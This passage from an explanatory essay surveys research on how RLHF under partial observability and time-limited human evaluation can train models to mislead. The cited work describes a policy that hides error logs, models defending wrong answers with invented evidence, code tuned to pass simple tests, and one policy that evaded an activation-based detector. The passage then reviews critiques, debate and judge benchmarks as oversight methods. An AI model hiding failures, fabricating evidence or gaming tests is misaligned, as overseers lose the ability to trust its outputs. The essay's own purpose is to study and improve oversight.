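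This tie affects what the policy learns. If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that logs normally achieves an average value of 1 and appears to achieve 1. An assistant that hides its errors achieves 0.5 but appears to achieve 2.5, so RLHF trains the policy to hide errors. Normal logging would look better only if evaluators believed the chance of a hidden failure was above 80 percent. In simulations of this example with different values, the trained policy switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where Lang and colleagues had calculated.

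They call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it relative to a reference policy if evaluators overestimate its results more on average and its results also look better to them. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 2 and the apparent value from 1 to 2.5. The definition does not require the policy to intend anything.

Evaluators can also be too suspicious. Suppose a successful installation of NumPy leaves the log empty, and evaluators think it equally likely that the assistant skipped the job. If success is worth 5 and skipping is worth 0, they value the empty log at 2.5. A detailed log would prove that the installation worked, but it annoys the reader and lowers the value to 4. The policy learns to write the detailed log. This is called overjustification, which means that a policy reduces the evaluators' average underestimate but lowers the true value.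 A policy that summarizes contracts might do the same by quoting every clause to prove it read them, when the reader wanted a short answer.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur under fairly general conditions. Assume that what happened fully determines what evaluators see. If the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly optimal one. The result also covers DPO, because DPO learns from the same choices.

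### Differences that feedback cannot determine

Ordinary RLHF interprets the evaluators' choices as if they had seen everything. Suppose the developer knows better, and even knows that evaluators who see an empty log suspect a hidden failure 20 percent of the time. Once the visible outcomes have fixed the scale, the comparisons reveal that

0.2 × value of hidden failure + 0.8 × value of skipping = −1.

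The true values, −5 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do −1 and −1, and 15 and −5. With the last pair, hiding a failure would be the best thing the assistant could do. All three pairs predict the same choices in every comparison, so even unlimited data could not identify the true pair.

Other comparisons sometimes supply the missing information. Suppose a different kind of log makes evaluators think the two possibilities are equally likely, and we infer from their choices that they value that log at −2.5. This gives a second equation for the two unknowns, and only −5 and 0 satisfy both equations. In Lang and colleagues' general version, the remaining ambiguity consists of all changes to the values that leave every one of the evaluators' averages the same and that could result from assigning rewards to individual states. Some ambiguity remains in their CUDA example, but none remains in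 the NumPy example, even though evaluators still cannot see what happened.

Lang and colleagues also tested a learning method that takes the evaluators' beliefs into account. It found the best policy in three of four small simulations, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. In one of the three, the theory predicted some remaining ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. If no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. In practice, developers rarely know what annotators believe about the things they did not check, and these beliefs differ from person to person. The researchers suggest mixing cheap evaluations with a few expensive ones in which the evaluator sees everything, or letting evaluators question the policy about what it did.

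### When approval rises and correctness does not

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiments to show this with human evaluators and ordinary RLHF. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks whose right answers were known. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

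The evaluators had only three minutes per question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. For programs, they had ten minutes and could run their own tests. In a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a program a training reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. The full set averaged 34 tests, but a correct program received the same reward as one that passed only the two simplest. This crude reward still correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

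The question-answering task used two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on judgments of similar answers and arguments. RLHF barely changed how often the policy was right in any of the three set-ups, but it changed the evaluations considerably:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
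| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

An error rate of 58.5 percent on a question with two options is worse than tossing a coin. If every question were like the average one and evaluators erred independently, a majority vote of 101 evaluators would be wrong about 96 percent of the time. The task-specific reward model had learned from careful labels by evaluators who worked without a time limit, but this did not prevent the high error rate.

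The evaluators' comments help explain the change. The trained policy defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. A detector that reads a model's internal activations had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on this policy.

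These models were small by today's standards, and more time would have helped the evaluators, so the effects may differ in size for current systems. A much larger and more recent dataset suggests that experts' approval can also diverge from quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares 26,804 blinded choices by clinicians with more than 376,000 ratings on separate criteria, using outputs from 13 language models in 76 medical specialties. It concludes that the choices are a poor proxy for clinical safety, and examines whether clinicians favour long answers and dislike cautious ones.

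The cause is different from the one in the penalty-clause example, because the safety measures in that study also came from clinicians, who could recognise inaccurate or harmful advice when asked about it directly. The overall choice loses that kind of difference, but a developer can recover it by asking about accuracy and harm separately. Separate questions won't help if nobody can see the difference.

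### Critiques and unexplained knowledge

Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge on their own. The simplest method is to have a model point out flaws, which relies on flaws being easier to verify than to find. For example, a lawyer who would never have looked for a new ruling can check one in minutes if the model's critique names the court and the date.

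In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training data that annotators had rated as flawless, so a model could detect some of the differences that human labels missed. But it also invented bugs. Annotators who can't check its criticisms may mark down whichever response receives the more impressive ones, which would turn a tie between two good responses into an arbitrary preference.

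Critiques fail in a less obvious way when a model recognises a flawed answer but does not explain the flaw. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tests for this by comparing three abilities on the same tasks:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of the answers that the model writes.
- Discrimination (D) is the quality of the answer that it picks from several by predicting which ones contain flaws.
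- Critique (C) is the quality of the answer picked when the model criticises each one and a person checks whether the criticisms are valid and how serious they are.

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a set of legal questions correctly. When it chooses among four of its own answers, the chosen one is right 80 percent of the time, but when people choose with the help of its critiques, the figure is only 65 percent. The 20-point difference between the model's choices and its usual answers shows that it can recognise better answers than it usually writes. The 15-point difference between its choices and people's shows that its critiques leave out much of what it uses to choose. The measurements in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not put into critiques.

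This gives a developer a way to look for hidden differences behind a tie. If a discriminator that did well on questions with known answers keeps ranking summary B above summary A, and no critique gives a reason that the lawyers accept, the pair is worth sending to a specialist. The ranking alone is not enough to label B as better, since the discriminator may be responding only to B's style.

The comparison is itself biased. C came out higher than D on adding numbers, alphabetising words and a reading-comprehension task. The researchers attribute this to C getting help from the person who checks the critiques, while D relies on a model that predicts people's labels imperfectly. A fairer version replaces the person with a model that predicts how helpful people would find each critique. The researchers expect this to make no difference for very large models, because such labels should become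 easy to predict. Even then, on questions where people find a false critique helpful, the model would learn to predict their mistake.

### Debate

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model has an incentive to expose the other's errors. The policies in the experiments by Wen and colleagues argued unopposed, so there was no opponent to quote the passage that contradicted an invented piece of evidence.

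*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions from the same dataset. The judges could not read the passage, but the debaters could quote from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60 percent without one.

That task suited debate because one answer was right, both debaters could read the evidence, and the judges could rely on the quotations. For the penalty clause, debate should work if B's advocate knows about the ruling and the lawyers can look it up. If neither debater knows about the ruling, neither argument will include the fact that decides the question. Debate can also fail when the correct case takes far longer to explain than a plausible wrong one. If the summaries are equally good, a judge who must choose will reward the better debater, so the form should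 allow a tie.

### Splitting the task and running tests

Another approach is to replace one hard judgment with several easier ones, so that nobody needs to be able to judge a whole response. For the contract, one person could identify the law that governs it, a second could search for recent rulings on penalty clauses, and a third could compare the summaries with what the first two found.

Errors add up across the steps. If a judgment depends on ten checks and each is right 95 percent of the time, all ten will be right only about 60 percent of the time. Splitting a judgment into checks also helps only if they include the question that matters. Someone has to think of searching for recent rulings, just as someone has to think of an error before planting it in a controlled edit. Some qualities, such as whether an argument is coherent, may not show up in any of the parts.

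Tests can reveal a difference between responses by giving the evaluator another observation. In the CUDA example, a search for partly installed files could distinguish a hidden failure from a skipped installation, so the evaluator would no longer have to give them the same value. Programs are well suited to testing because a computer can run thousands of tests, but a policy trained on a fixed set of tests learns to pass those particular tests. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the policy learned to write programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write. Hidden tests, or tests written after the program, are harder to exploit.

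Judges can also use tools to look things up. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) had ten language models judge how innovative scientific papers were, in six fields from physics to finance. Models given nine tools for looking up publication data generally did better than models with no tools or with ordinary web search. The advantage varied by model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results fell sharply when it relied on the tools alone. The reference scores came from an index built on publication databases, so the tools may have helped partly by giving the judges data similar to the data behind those scores.

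### Judging research proposals

Some work cannot be tested at the time someone has to judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such case, proposals for AI safety research, and used agreement with experienced researchers as a substitute for ground truth. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. For each proposal, four of the ten participating researchers gave scores from 1 to 5, discussed the proposal in pairs and then revised their scores.

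The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both scores and gave them at least 2 points apart. Scores from researchers who were not in that person's discussion favored the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60 percent of the time, and the worst did so 41 percent of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the best result is barely distinguishable from chance.

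Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 5, the most recent of the 19, scored 51 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest, scored 56. Seven models scored between 41 and 49 percent. Scores that close to 50 percent could be due to chance, but a score well below it would suggest that a model consistently picks responses for a quality the researchers do not value.

The figure for human agreement is also uncertain, because four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those pairs, researchers agree about 70 percent of the time and Fable 5 scores 62 percent, so the gap between them shrinks from 17 points to 8. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

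Baig and colleagues asked five models to judge separately which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall verdicts closely followed their ratings of importance (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings hardly predicted the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their ratings of novelty predicted the labels better (0.36 to 0.51) but were almost unrelated to the overall verdicts. So the models could detect a difference that correlated with the researchers' preferences, but did not use it when choosing.

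They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 points, though this comparison used only 18 pairs.

### Hard to judge, or nearly equal in worth

Before the discussions, researchers who compared two proposals for the same question agreed only 53 percent of the time. The proposals might have been nearly equal, or might have differed in ways the researchers could not see.

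The agreement rate cannot settle this. If the gaps that two researchers perceive follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of pairs on which they agree is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π,

where ρ is the correlation between their perceived gaps. Agreement of 53 percent implies a ρ of about 0.09. If each perceived gap is the true gap plus independent noise, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from true gaps, which is the reliability coefficient from the section on tests. The noise in the researchers' judgments would then be about three times as large as the typical true gap. Both could be small or both could be enormous, and the agreement rate would be the same.

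Many of the proposals may have been close in quality. The same model wrote them all, and several rounds of filtering had removed the ones it rated as weak. In the full dataset, 72 percent of the scores were 2 or 3.

The recorded discussions provide evidence that many were hard to judge. Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the main cause of each disagreement:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
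|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Closer reading, clearer writing or a literature search could resolve the 32 percent of disagreements that involve misreading, confusing text or earlier work. Experiments might resolve another 23 percent. In another 21 percent, people see the difference but assign different weights, and more information might not resolve these disagreements.

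The researchers had little time to read closely, so more time might raise agreement. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* calculated that reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal, and also objected that the models had no web search and wrote little before answering. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement with researchers outside the discussion, which went from 53 to 49 percent. Agreement rose only for judgments that the researchers were strongly confident about, from 59 to 68 percent, and that increase could be chance because there were only about 70 comparisons at each stage.

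The explanation probably differs between the benchmark and the rest of the data. Agreement of 77 percent would be surprising if the two responses in each of the 92 selected pairs were equally good, unless the researchers simply had similar tastes. For most of the remaining pairs, the scores give little reason to prefer either explanation.

A better test would be to carry out both projects and compare the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) does something similar for experiment design. A model or a human expert chooses the experiments for a fixed research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the task scores the result. On eight such tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempt to reach the same score (an estimated factor of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments is a different skill from choosing projects,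 so this does not contradict the poor results on *TASTE*. In this case, measured results can reveal differences that reviewers might have missed.

Results would still not show that the reviewers should have known which proposal would prove more valuable. Two proposals can be equally promising given everything known today, and one can later prove far more valuable because a technique happened to generalise. Equal scores would have been correct when the reviewers gave them, and a funder who could afford only one project could have done no better than toss a coin.
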